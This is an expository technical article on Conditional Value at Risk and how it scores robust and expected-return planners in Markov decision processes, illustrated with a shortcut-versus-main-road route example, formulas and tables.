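# Conditional Value at Risk as a test of robust planners, and why maximising expected return is a different goal

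## Planners, models and the spread of returns

Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR) is the average result over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. Banks use it to measure financial risk. Researchers in robotics and machine learning use it to compare planners, the programs that choose a course of action when the result depends partly on chance.

Over many runs, a planner with only a rough description of its environment may do better in the bad runs than a planner with an exact description. This can happen when the planner with the rough description plans for the worst version of the environment it describes, while the other picks the actions with the best average result. The outcome doesn't require a bug, though it can look like one. The two planners maximise different quantities, and neither quantity is CVaR.

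### Policies, episodes and returns

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move, and a table of transition probabilities, which lists the chance of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) treats the harder case of partial observability, where the planner cannot see the state and acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the states it may be in.

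A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it broadly as a map from the whole history to a probability for each action. The simplest policies are tables with one fixed action per state, which are easier to store and much easier to explain to the people who use them.

Following a policy from a starting state until the process stops produces one episode. The return of the episode is the total reward that the planner collects in it. Many authors discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

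$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t. Since the transitions are random, G is random too: the same policy in the same environment can do well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. A policy and a table of transition probabilities together fix how likely each return is, and those probabilities make up the return distribution.

Most of the field's notation refers directly to the mean of the return distribution. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued that the distribution matters in its own right, and that earlier work had used it only for specific purposes such as risk-aware behaviour. The basic reason it matters, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that two actions may have the same expected return but very different risks.

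### A shortcut and a main road

The running example is a route planner that chooses once between a shortcut and a main road. The shortcut returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −50, for a crash, with probability 0.05. The main road always returns 6. The MDP has one junction, two actions and a few end states. Each episode is one trip, and there is no discounting.

An expected-return planner picks the policy with the highest mean return under the model it has:

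$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[G]$$

Here π is the policy and P is the table of transition probabilities. Suppose the planner has the true model, meaning the actual transition probabilities of the test environment. The shortcut has a mean return of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 and the main road has a mean return of 6, so the planner takes the shortcut.

That calculation doesn't measure how widely the returns are spread around 7. A road that returned 7 on every trip would get the same score as one that returned 10 on 999 trips in a thousand and −2,990 on the remaining one.

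In the doctoral thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) defends this indifference when the same policy runs many times, because variation between runs averages out. Rigter also gives a medical example where it is unsuitable. An aggressive treatment may have the best outcome for most patients but serious consequences for a minority, and a patient who goes through it once might reasonably prefer a milder plan with a slightly worse typical outcome.

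### Planning with a set of models

Planners seldom have the true model. They rely on transition probabilities estimated from records or on a simulator, and both contain errors. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) observe in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that optimal policies can be very sensitive to these errors. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) list several reasons a simulator differs from the real system, including limited data, changing conditions and simplification. An expected-return planner that treats its model as correct is exposed to all of these errors. Worse, Rigter notes that optimising a policy inside a learned model tends to steer it towards situations where the model overestimates its return.

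The robust planner is a response to that problem. Iyengar (2005), whose paper began as the technical report *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), and Nilim and El Ghaoui gave it its standard form. Instead of one model the planner has an ambiguity set, a collection $\mathcal{U}$ of models that it treats as possible, and it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[G]$$

For each policy, the formula computes the mean return under every model in the set and keeps the lowest. It then selects the policy whose lowest mean is highest. Researchers often describe this as a game against an adversary called Nature, who sees the policy and then picks the model that gives it the lowest mean return.

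Suppose the robust planner knows the payoffs of both roads but knows only that the crash probability p lies between 0.02 and 0.10. The shortcut's mean return is

$$10(1-p) - 50p = 10 - 60p$$

which runs from 8.8 at p = 0.02 down to 10 − 60 × 0.10 = 4 at p = 0.10. The main road returns 6 under every model in the set. Since 4 is less than 6, the robust planner takes the main road.

The robust planner's choice depends only on the upper end of the range for p. The two roads have equal means at p = 1/15, or about 0.067. If the range had been 0.02 to 0.06, the worst mean on the shortcut would have been 6.4, and the robust planner would have taken the shortcut like the other planner.

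Averaging over the range would also have changed the answer. A planner that treated every p between 0.02 and 0.10 as equally likely would use the midpoint, 0.06, value the shortcut at 6.4 and take it. Whether that is sensible depends on the grounds for the weights. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary uncertainty, where one can reasonably choose such weights, from Knightian uncertainty, where there is no basis for choosing them, and reserves the worst-case rule for the Knightian kind.

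### Where the ambiguity set comes from

In practice the set usually comes from data. Grand-Clément describes the most direct construction, which is to estimate each transition probability from observed frequencies, put a confidence interval around it, and include every model whose probabilities fall within the intervals. Five crashes in a hundred recorded trips on the shortcut would give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.11, close to the range in the example.

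In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui object that such intervals represent statistical error poorly in larger problems and lead to very conservative policies. They prefer to admit every model under which the observed data would have been likely enough. Dam and colleagues start from a simulator and admit every model within a chosen distance of it. The choice of distance can matter as much as the planning algorithm. If the distance is too small, the set may miss the true model, and if it is too large, the planner gives up return to guard against models it would never encounter.

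A set of models built from data carries a guarantee, which Grand-Clément sets as an exercise. If the set contains the true model with probability 95 per cent, then the robust policy's mean return is at least the worst-case value the planner computed, with at least the same probability. This guarantee applies only to the mean and does not limit how low the return of a single episode can be.

In problems with many steps, the planner also needs a way to find the worst model without searching through all of them. An expected-return planner works backwards from the end: the value of a state is the best that any action offers in immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. Iyengar proved that the robust planner can do the same, with one extra minimisation at each step:

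$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\big[\,r(s,a,s') + V(s')\,\big]$$

V(s) is the robust value of state s, and $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ is the set of admissible next-state probabilities after action a. The recursion is valid if the set is *rectangular*, meaning that Nature's choice at one state and action doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere. Grand-Clément shows that without some structure of this kind, even computing the worst-case mean of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, and so intractable in practice for large problems.

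Rectangularity also makes the planner more cautious. If a trip crosses two bridges, the planner may know that only one is dangerously icy but not which. A rectangular set allows both to be icy at once, so the planner prepares for a trip that cannot happen. Rigter gives this as one reason robust policies are often overly conservative. The road example avoids this problem because it involves only one decision.

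### Chance and ignorance

The two planners differ in how they treat ignorance, which is easily confused with chance. Chance is the randomness that remains when the model is fully known. Even if we know that p is exactly 0.05, we can't say whether today's trip will end in a crash. Ignorance means not knowing p. The literature calls chance *aleatoric* uncertainty and ignorance *epistemic* uncertainty. Iyengar instead uses "uncertainty" for random quantities with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities, which is where the set gets its name.

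*Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates the spread due to chance from the spread due to ignorance by giving each its own distribution, and the same can be done for the shortcut. For any fixed p, the return is either 10 or −50, depending on chance. Because p is uncertain, the *mean* return could be anywhere from 4 to 8.8. The robust planner rejected the shortcut because its lowest possible mean was 4, and it counted the −50 only as part of that average.

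A robust planner is therefore "risk neutral but ambiguity averse", as *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) puts it. Fifty crashes in a thousand recorded trips would narrow the interval for the crash probability to about 0.04 to 0.065. The worst-case mean on the shortcut would then be about 6.1, and the robust planner would switch to that route. The road would be as dangerous as before, with one trip in twenty ending at −50, but the planner would have less uncertainty to guard against. With the wider interval, its caution happened to keep it clear of the crashes.

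### Two policies in the same test

Both planners are now tested in the true environment, where p is 0.05. The robust planner still works from the range 0.02 to 0.10. The expected-return planner takes the shortcut and averages 7, while the robust planner takes the main road and gets 6. No planner can beat the expected-return planner on mean return here, because it chose the policy with the highest mean under the same model that the test uses.

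The return distributions are quite different. The main road always returns 6. The shortcut returns 10 on nineteen trips in twenty, on average, and −50 on the other. Someone who will make the trip thousands of times and can absorb the crashes has good reason to prefer the shortcut, but someone who will make it once, with a passenger, may not.

A test that reports one figure per planner has to reduce each of these distributions to a single number. Statisticians call any rule for doing so a risk measure. Grand-Clément describes it as assigning a score to a random variable, and gives the expectation as one example. The remaining question is which risk measure to use for scoring two planners whose choices differ in spread as well as in mean.

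## Defining CVaR and computing it at a chosen level

The tail level α is the fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst, that CVaR averages. At α = 0.1, it averages only the worst tenth. The definition of CVaR uses the return at the upper edge of that tenth, called the Value at Risk (VaR).

### Value at Risk

To find the VaR of a policy, sort its possible returns from worst to best and add up their probabilities until the total reaches α. The return at which that happens is the VaR. In symbols, it is the α-quantile of the return distribution:

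$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) = q_\alpha(G) = \min\{x : P(G \le x) \ge \alpha\}$$

On the shortcut, a crash returns −50 with probability 0.05, which is less than the tail probability of 0.1. The next-lowest return is 10, which brings the cumulative probability to 1, so the shortcut's VaR at α = 0.1 is 10. The main road always returns 6, so its VaR is 6. Ranking the roads by VaR at this level would put the shortcut first, even though crashes make up half of its worst tenth of outcomes.

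VaR can also change abruptly with α. The shortcut's VaR is −50 at α = 0.05, where the crashes exactly fill the tail, but 10 at α = 0.051. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call such instability "distressing" when enormous sums of money may depend on the measure.

### Averaging over the tail

CVaR replaces the return at the edge of the tail with the average of all the returns inside it:

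$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q_u(G)\,du$$

As u rises from 0 to α, the quantile $q_u$ moves through the worst returns in order, starting with the lowest, and stays at each one for an interval of u equal in length to that return's probability. Dividing the integral of $q_u$ over this range by α gives the average of these returns. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) derives this form and shows that "expected shortfall", as defined there, is the same quantity as CVaR.

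For the shortcut, $q_u$ is −50 up to u = 0.05 and 10 after that, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} = \frac{0.05 \times (-50) + 0.05 \times 10}{0.1} = -20$$

The main road returns 6 throughout its tail, so its CVaR at 0.1 is 6. The shortcut's mean return is 1 higher than the main road's, but its CVaR at 0.1 is 26 lower.

Half of the shortcut's tail consists of trips on which nothing went wrong, because the tail covers the worst tenth of outcomes and crashes make up only a twentieth. The calculation therefore splits the probability of the outcome at the tail's edge, which is the return of 10. Of that outcome's 0.95 probability, 0.05 falls inside the tail and 0.90 outside.

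Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, a paper on planning by tree search, give the rule for any finite list of outcomes. Sort the returns so that $x_1 \le \dots \le x_m$, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$. Let $c_j$ be the sum of the first j probabilities, with $c_0 = 0$, and let k be the first position at which $c_k$ reaches α. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} p_i x_i + (\alpha - c_{k-1})\,x_k\right)$$

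Every outcome before position k is weighted by its full probability. Outcome k, whose return is the VaR, is weighted only by the probability still needed to bring the total to α. Once the list is sorted, CVaR can be computed in a single pass.

The split matters even when no outcome dominates. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) uses an example with six equally likely outcomes. A tail of 1/3 holds the two worst, and CVaR is their average. A tail of 5/12 holds two and a half outcomes, so the two worst get a weight of 2/5 each and the third worst gets 1/5. If the three worst returns were −30, −10 and 0, CVaR would be −20 with the smaller tail and −16 with the larger.

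### A common shorthand that gives the wrong number

The common description of CVaR as the mean of the returns at or below VaR gives the wrong value for the shortcut. The VaR there is 10 and every trip returns 10 or less, so this mean covers the whole distribution and equals 7. A comparison that used it would report the ordinary mean as CVaR and rank the shortcut above the main road, 7 to 6. The mistake is easy to make in code, where the obvious program finds the 0.1 quantile of the sampled returns and averages every return at or below it.

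A formula from Acerbi and Tasche makes the error visible:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[G\,\mathbf{1}_{\{G \le q_\alpha\}}\big] - q_\alpha\,\big(P(G \le q_\alpha) - \alpha\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the return is at or below VaR and 0 otherwise. The first term sums the returns at or below VaR, weighted by their probabilities, and the second subtracts the contribution of the excess probability at VaR. For the shortcut this gives 7 − 10 × 0.9 = −2, and dividing by 0.1 gives −20. The shorthand omits the second term and divides by the total probability of returns at or below VaR, which here is 1.

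Averaging only the returns strictly below VaR errs in the other direction, giving −50, because it leaves out the ordinary trips. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR always lies between these two figures, inclusive, and that it is a weighted average of VaR and the mean of the returns strictly below VaR. On the shortcut each weight is one half, so CVaR is half of 10 plus half of −50, which is again −20.

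All three calculations agree if no single return has positive probability, as with a smoothly varying return. Planning problems with a few end states or a cap on the score don't meet that condition. Acerbi and Tasche point to an earlier paper on CVaR that overlooked the condition and stated the shorthand as a general identity.

Only the formula or the code shows which calculation produced a published figure, because the names are used inconsistently. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) assumed a smooth distribution and listed "tail VaR" and "mean shortfall" as other names for CVaR. In their 2002 paper, they matched "tail VaR" to the at-or-below average and "mean shortfall" to the strictly-below average.

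### CVaR as the solution of a maximisation

The 1999 paper also introduced a way to compute CVaR without finding the quantile first. Written for returns, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{w}\left\{\,w - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w - G)^+\big]\right\}$$

Here $w$ is a trial threshold, and $(w-G)^+$ is the amount by which the return $G$ falls below $w$, or zero if it does not.

The best w turns out to be the VaR. Raising w by one small unit adds one unit to the first term. It also adds one unit of shortfall in every outcome below w, so the penalty grows by P(G < w)/α. The net gain is

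$$1 - \frac{P(G < w)}{\alpha}$$

which is positive while less than α of the probability lies below w and negative once more than α does. The maximum is at the crossing point, and that is the α-quantile. If a single outcome carries the total past α, the slope switches from positive to negative at that outcome without passing through zero, and the maximum is still there.

At w = VaR, the expected shortfall below the threshold equals α times the gap between VaR and the tail average. Dividing by α gives the gap, and subtracting the gap from VaR gives the tail average, which is CVaR.

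On the shortcut at α = 0.1, only crashes return less than a threshold w between −50 and 10. The expression in braces is then w − 0.05(w + 50)/0.1, or 0.5w − 25, which rises to −20 at w = 10. When w is above 10, every trip returns less than w, and the expression becomes 70 − 9w, which falls as w increases. The maximum is therefore −20, at w = 10, which is the VaR.

This form is most useful for optimisation, because a program can search over policies and thresholds together to find the highest CVaR, without computing a new quantile for each policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that this joint search reaches the same optimum as maximising CVaR directly. For a financial portfolio with sampled scenarios, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve at large scale.

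### What VaR leaves out

If a crash on the shortcut returned −5,000 instead of −50, the VaR at α = 0.1 would still be 10, but CVaR would fall from −20 to −2,495. VaR marks where the tail begins and does not measure how bad the returns inside it are.

Rockafellar and Uryasev hedged a portfolio of Japanese shares and options. At α = 0.05, one hedged portfolio had a VaR of +205,927 and a CVaR of −1,183,040. An investor who looked only at the VaR would know that the portfolio gains at least 205,927 with probability 0.95, but not that it loses more than a million on average in the remaining 5% of cases.

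VaR and CVaR carry the same information when returns follow a normal distribution. In that case, VaR at α = 0.1 is the mean minus about 1.28 standard deviations, and CVaR is the mean minus about 1.75 standard deviations. The choice between the measures matters most for planners that usually succeed but occasionally crash, because their returns are far from normally distributed.

Sarykalin and colleagues argue that VaR may be more reliable than CVaR when the model of the extreme tail is poor, because VaR disregards that tail, and that estimates of VaR are statistically more stable. This objection to CVaR also applies to tests of planners, since the penalty for a crash is often a designer's guess. For the shortcut at α = 0.1, CVaR changes by half a point for every point of that penalty. But switching to VaR would hardly help, because at this level it gives the shortcut a score of 10 however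 large the penalty is. It makes more sense to keep CVaR and check whether the ranking stays the same under other plausible penalties.

### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk ought to have, and called a measure with all of them coherent. For a score on returns, where higher is better, the properties amount to this:

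- If one policy returns at least as much as another in every possible situation, its score is at least as high.
- Adding a fixed amount to every return adds the same amount to the score.
- Multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- The score of two returns added together is at least the sum of their separate scores.

Acerbi and Tasche show that CVaR is monotone, translation invariant, positively homogeneous and subadditive at every level, provided the calculation splits the outcome at the tail's cutoff and counts only the share of its probability needed to fill the tail. Positive homogeneity means that a change of units can't alter a ranking, and translation invariance means that a fixed fee charged once per episode can't either.

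Some familiar scores, such as the mean minus one standard deviation, lack the first property. A policy that always returns 0 scores 0. A policy that returns 0 nine times in ten and 100 otherwise has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so it scores −20, although it never does worse than the first policy. Sarykalin and colleagues reject scores that combine the mean and standard deviation in this way for this reason.

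VaR lacks the last property. Acerbi and Tasche demonstrate this with two bonds that never default together. Suppose each defaults with probability 0.06 and then loses 100, and take α = 0.1. Each bond has a VaR of 0, because its default probability is below α. The pair loses 100 with probability 0.12, so its VaR is −100. CVaR is −60 for each bond and −100 for the pair, which is better than the sum of −120. A fleet operator can therefore add up the CVaR of each vehicle's return to get a lower bound on the CVaR of the whole fleet's return, but adding up VaRs doesn't guarantee a lower bound on the fleet's VaR.

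Coherence is a reason to prefer CVaR to VaR, but not to prefer it to expected return or the worst possible outcome, which are also coherent measures.

### From the mean to the worst outcome

At α = 1, the tail contains every outcome, so CVaR is the mean. Lowering α removes the best returns still in the tail, so CVaR falls or stays the same, and Acerbi and Tasche prove that it changes continuously. Once α is no larger than the probability of the worst outcome, CVaR equals that outcome.

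For the shortcut, CVaR is 10 − 3/α at every level from 0.05 upwards, and −50 below that.

| Tail level α | Shortcut, VaR | Shortcut, CVaR | Main road, VaR and CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −50 | −50 | 6 |
| 0.05 | −50 | −50 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −20 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 10 | −2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 6 |

The main road has the higher CVaR at every level below 0.75, so it would score higher even on a test that averaged over the worse half of all trips.

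Trinh and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which one action always returns 5 and another returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 5, so their CVaRs are equal at α = 1. At every smaller α the certain return has the higher CVaR, and for α up to 0.5 the gamble's CVaR is 0.

The worst outcome in one model differs from the worst model in a robust planner's ambiguity set. The two are related because CVaR also equals the lowest mean that a limited reweighting of the outcomes can produce.

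### Costs, signs and confidence levels

Papers use different conventions for CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev use losses and define the level as the share of outcomes outside the tail, so their usual levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to α = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. Acerbi and Tasche use returns and a small α but reverse the sign of the result, so a higher figure means more risk. Trinh and colleagues average the lower tail of returns and do not reverse the sign.

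| Published convention | α | What to do with the score | Published score of the shortcut | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns, level 0.1 | 0.1 | Nothing | −20 | −20 |
| Returns, level 0.1, higher is worse | 0.1 | Change the sign | 20 | −20 |
| Costs, level 0.9 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | Change the sign | 20 | −20 |
| Costs, level 0.1 as the size of the tail | 0.1 | Change the sign | 20 | −20 |

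Misreading the level can reverse a ranking. If someone takes a published level of 0.9 to mean α = 0.9, the shortcut scores about 6.67 and ranks above the main road. Copying formulas between conventions causes similar errors. The tutorial by Sarykalin and colleagues uses losses and levels near 1, but it also includes an integral for expected shortfall that runs from 0 up to the level. Under the tutorial's own definitions, that integral averages the smallest losses.

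The shortcut is a convenient way to check unfamiliar code. At a tail of 0.1, the correct result is −20. A result of 7 suggests that the code uses the at-or-below shorthand, 6.67 that the level was misread, and 10 that the code averages over the best tenth instead of the worst.

### Choosing the level

The levels customary in finance are only a convention. In a test of planners, the choice of α should depend partly on how often bad runs occur. Suppose a crash returns −50 and every other trip returns 10. CVaR is then −50 whenever the crash probability is at least α, so at α = 0.01 a road with a crash on one trip in twenty gets the same score as a road with a crash on one trip in a hundred. For the score to reflect the frequency of crashes as well as their severity, α has to be larger than the crash rates being compared. If α is much larger, ordinary trips fill most of the tail and the score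 comes close to the mean.

The level also reflects how much harm is tolerable. When the crash probability p is at most α, the shortcut's CVaR is 10 − 60p/α, which equals the main road's 6 when p = α/15. At α = 1, the shortcut is acceptable up to one crash in 15 trips, the rate at which the two means are equal. At α = 0.1 the limit is one in 150, and at α = 0.01 it is one in 1,500. Few people have an opinion about α, but many could say how often they would accept a crash in exchange for 4 extra points on every other trip, and that rate determines α.

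The number of rollouts, the simulated episodes used to sample a policy's return, limits how small α can be in practice. A thousand rollouts put a hundred episodes in the tail at α = 0.1 but only ten at α = 0.01, where sampling error is much larger. If the tolerable crash rate requires a smaller α than the planned number of rollouts can support, the test needs more rollouts. Raising α instead would change how much harm counts as acceptable.

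A planner that maximises CVaR needs its level before it starts to plan. Trinh and colleagues use the same level for planning and evaluation. Evaluating such a planner at a different level would measure a quantity it didn't maximise.

The experimenter should fix α before seeing any results, because the choice can change which planner ranks higher. Suppose one planner's trips return −50 with probability 0.01 and another's return −10 with probability 0.1, while all their other trips return 10. The second planner's CVaR is −10 at α = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. The first planner's is 4, −2 and −50 respectively, so it ranks higher at the first two levels and lower at the third. All three levels are in common use, so an experimenter who had already seen the returns could pick a level that favours either planner and justify the choice by precedent. Plotting each planner's CVaR against α shows where the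 order changes, but the experimenter still has to name in advance the level that decides the ranking.

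## Why an expected-return planner with the true model can score lower

An expected-return planner with the true model finds the policy with the highest mean return in the test environment. A high mean puts very little limit on how bad the policy's worst episodes are. In the road example, this planner's CVaR at α = 0.1 is −20, while the robust planner, which is given only a range for the crash probability, scores 6.

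This comparison changes both what the planner knows and what it maximises. To see the effect of knowledge alone, we can give the robust planner the true model as well. Its ambiguity set then contains only that model, so the lowest mean in the set is the true mean, and the planner becomes an expected-return planner. It switches to the shortcut, which raises its mean return, the quantity it maximises, from 6 to 7 but lowers its CVaR, the quantity the test measures, from 6 to −20.

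### What the true model guarantees

Let $\pi_E$ be the expected-return planner's policy and $\pi_R$ the robust planner's. Let $\pi_C$ be the policy of a CVaR-optimal planner, which uses the true model to find the highest CVaR at the level of the test. If the true model generates all the returns, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\pi_E}] \ge \mathbb{E}[G_{\pi_R}]$$

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_{\pi_E}) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_{\pi_C}), \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_{\pi_R}) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_{\pi_C})$$

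In each case, the planner on the larger side has searched all policies for the highest value of that quantity, using the same probabilities as the test. How the robust planner arrived at its policy doesn't matter.

Either $\pi_E$ or $\pi_R$ can have the higher CVaR. With a crash probability of 0.05, the robust planner is 26 points ahead at α = 0.1. If the true crash probability is instead 0.001 and the robust planner's range runs from 0 to 0.10, the robust planner still takes the main road and scores 6, but the shortcut's CVaR is 10 − 60 × 0.001/0.1 = 9.4.

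If returns have an upper limit, a high mean does put a floor under CVaR, though a low one. The mean of any return distribution is a weighted average of its tail and the rest:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) + (1-\alpha)\,A_\alpha$$

Here $A_\alpha$ is the average return outside the tail. If no episode can return more than M, then $A_\alpha$ is at most M, and so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) \ge \frac{\mathbb{E}[G] - (1-\alpha)M}{\alpha}$$

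For a mean of 7, returns of at most 10 and α = 0.1, CVaR can be no lower than (7 − 9)/0.1 = −20. The shortcut, which the expected-return planner chose, has exactly this CVaR because every trip outside its tail returns the maximum. If returns have no upper limit, CVaR can be arbitrarily low for the same mean.

The weighted average also shows how large a loss in the tail an expected-return planner will accept for a gain elsewhere. At α = 0.1 the tail has a weight of 0.1 and the rest a weight of 0.9, so the planner will accept a loss of up to 9 points in the worst tenth of episodes for each point gained in the other nine-tenths. The shortcut gains 4 points outside the tail and loses 26 inside it, which is within the 36 points the planner would have accepted. At α = 0.01 it will accept a loss of up to 99 points in the tail for each point gained outside it.

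The effect also appears outside toy examples. In *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) gave their planners the exact model in four domains. The expected-value planner had the best mean and the worst CVaR in all four.

### Splitting the robust planner's lead

The CVaR of $\pi_C$ is the ceiling for every planner in the test. Measuring both of the other planners against it splits the robust planner's lead into two losses:

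$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_{\pi_R}) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_{\pi_E}) = \underbrace{\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_{\pi_C}) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_{\pi_E})\big]}_{\text{lost by maximising the mean}} - \underbrace{\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_{\pi_C}) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_{\pi_R})\big]}_{\text{robust planner's shortfall}}$$

Neither planner can score above the CVaR optimum. The expected-return planner can fall short of it because it maximises the mean, and the robust planner scores higher when its own shortfall is smaller.

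With two roads and α = 0.1, the main road has the higher CVaR. The robust planner takes it, while the expected-return planner takes the shortcut, which has the higher mean but a CVaR 26 lower. The robust planner's lead is therefore 26. If the crash probability is 0.001, the shortcut has the higher CVaR. The robust planner still takes the main road, so its lead is −3.4.

The robust planner can also score much higher than the expected-return planner without choosing the road with the best CVaR. Suppose there is also a ring road that returns 7 with probability 0.99 and 0, when closed, with probability 0.01. Its mean is 6.93, just below the shortcut's, so the expected-return planner still takes the shortcut. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 7 − 7 × 0.01/0.1 = 6.3, the highest of the three roads. If the robust planner is given only an upper bound of 0.2 on the closure probability, the ring road's lowest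 possible mean is 5.6, so the planner stays on the main road. It still leads by 26, but its CVaR is 0.3 below the ring road's, while the expected-return planner's is 26.3 below.

A comparison of only two planners can't reveal that shortfall. A large lead for the robust planner mostly reflects how much CVaR the expected-return planner lost by maximising mean return, so it doesn't measure how good the robust planner is.

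### How the ranking changes with the tail level

The shortcut's CVaR, 10 − 3/α, equals the main road's at α = 0.75. The robust planner scores higher below that level, and the expected-return planner scores higher above it.

| Tail level α | Highest CVaR available | Lost by maximising the mean | Robust planner's shortfall | Robust planner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
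| 0.25 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 6.67 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same calculation works for any choice between a certain return s and a gamble that returns g normally and b, which is below s, with probability p. The crossover is at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{p\,(g-b)}{g-s}$$

The numerator is the average cost of the bad outcome, and the denominator is the gain on an ordinary episode. For the shortcut, these are 3 and 4. If the gamble's mean is only slightly higher than the certain return, the crossover is close to 1 and the certain return has the higher CVaR at nearly every level. The crossover falls as crashes become rarer, and with fewer than one crash in 150 trips, the shortcut has the higher CVaR even at α = 0.1.

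Plotting α × CVaR against α shows the crossover. Mansini, Ogryczak and Speranza (2006) call this plot the absolute Lorenz curve in *Conditional value at risk and related linear programming models for portfolio optimization*. The curve starts at zero, ends at the mean when α = 1, and is convex in between. If a policy's return is certain, its curve is a straight line. The further a curve sags below the straight line between its end points, the more the returns vary. The main road's line is 6α. The shortcut's curve falls to −2.5 at α = 0.05, then climbs along 10α − 3 to end at 7. The two cross at α = 0.75. An expected-return planner compares the curves only at α = 1, so it ignores how far they sag.

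### Normally distributed returns

The true-model planner can also score lower without any rare disaster. Suppose returns follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The u-quantile is then $\mu + \sigma z_u$, where $z_u$ is the u-quantile of the standard normal distribution. Averaging the quantiles from 0 to α gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \mu - \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

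where φ is the standard normal density. At α = 0.1, $z_\alpha$ is about −1.282 and the density there is about 0.1755, so the multiplier of σ is 1.755. It is about 1.27 at α = 0.25, 2.06 at 0.05 and 2.67 at 0.01.

If one policy has a mean return of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and another has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, an expected-return planner picks the first. At α = 0.1 the first policy scores 10 − 1.755 × 5 = 1.2, while the second scores 8 − 1.755 × 2 = 4.5. For the two to score equally at this level, the first policy's mean would have to be higher by 1.755 for each extra point of standard deviation, or about 5.3 in total, but it is only 2 higher. The first policy scores higher only when α is above a value just under 0.6.

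The formula is inaccurate when returns are far from normal. The shortcut's return has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of about 13.1, so the formula gives a CVaR of −16 at α = 0.1 and −20 at α = 0.05. The correct values are −20 and −50.

### When the highest mean also gives the highest CVaR

If nothing in the environment or the policies is random, each policy has a single return, which is both its mean and its CVaR at every level, so the expected-return planner with the true model can't score below any other planner.

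The policy with the highest expected return also has the highest CVaR if the policies' return distributions differ only in their means. Suppose two roads return 7 and 6 points, but both end in the same stretch of traffic, which takes a random number of points off the return. The traffic lowers CVaR by the same amount on both roads, so the first stays exactly 1 point ahead at every CVaR level. If returns are normally distributed, the policy with the highest mean also has the highest CVaR as long as its standard deviation is no larger than that of any other policy.

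Second-order stochastic dominance is the general condition. A policy with return X dominates one with return Y if

$$\mathbb{E}[(t - X)^+] \le \mathbb{E}[(t - Y)^+] \quad \text{for every } t$$

For every target t, X's average shortfall below t is no larger than Y's. *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024) traces the idea to Hadar and Russell in 1969 and Rothschild and Stiglitz in 1970. The relation is also called "increasing concave order", and for losses, actuaries call the corresponding relation stop-loss order.

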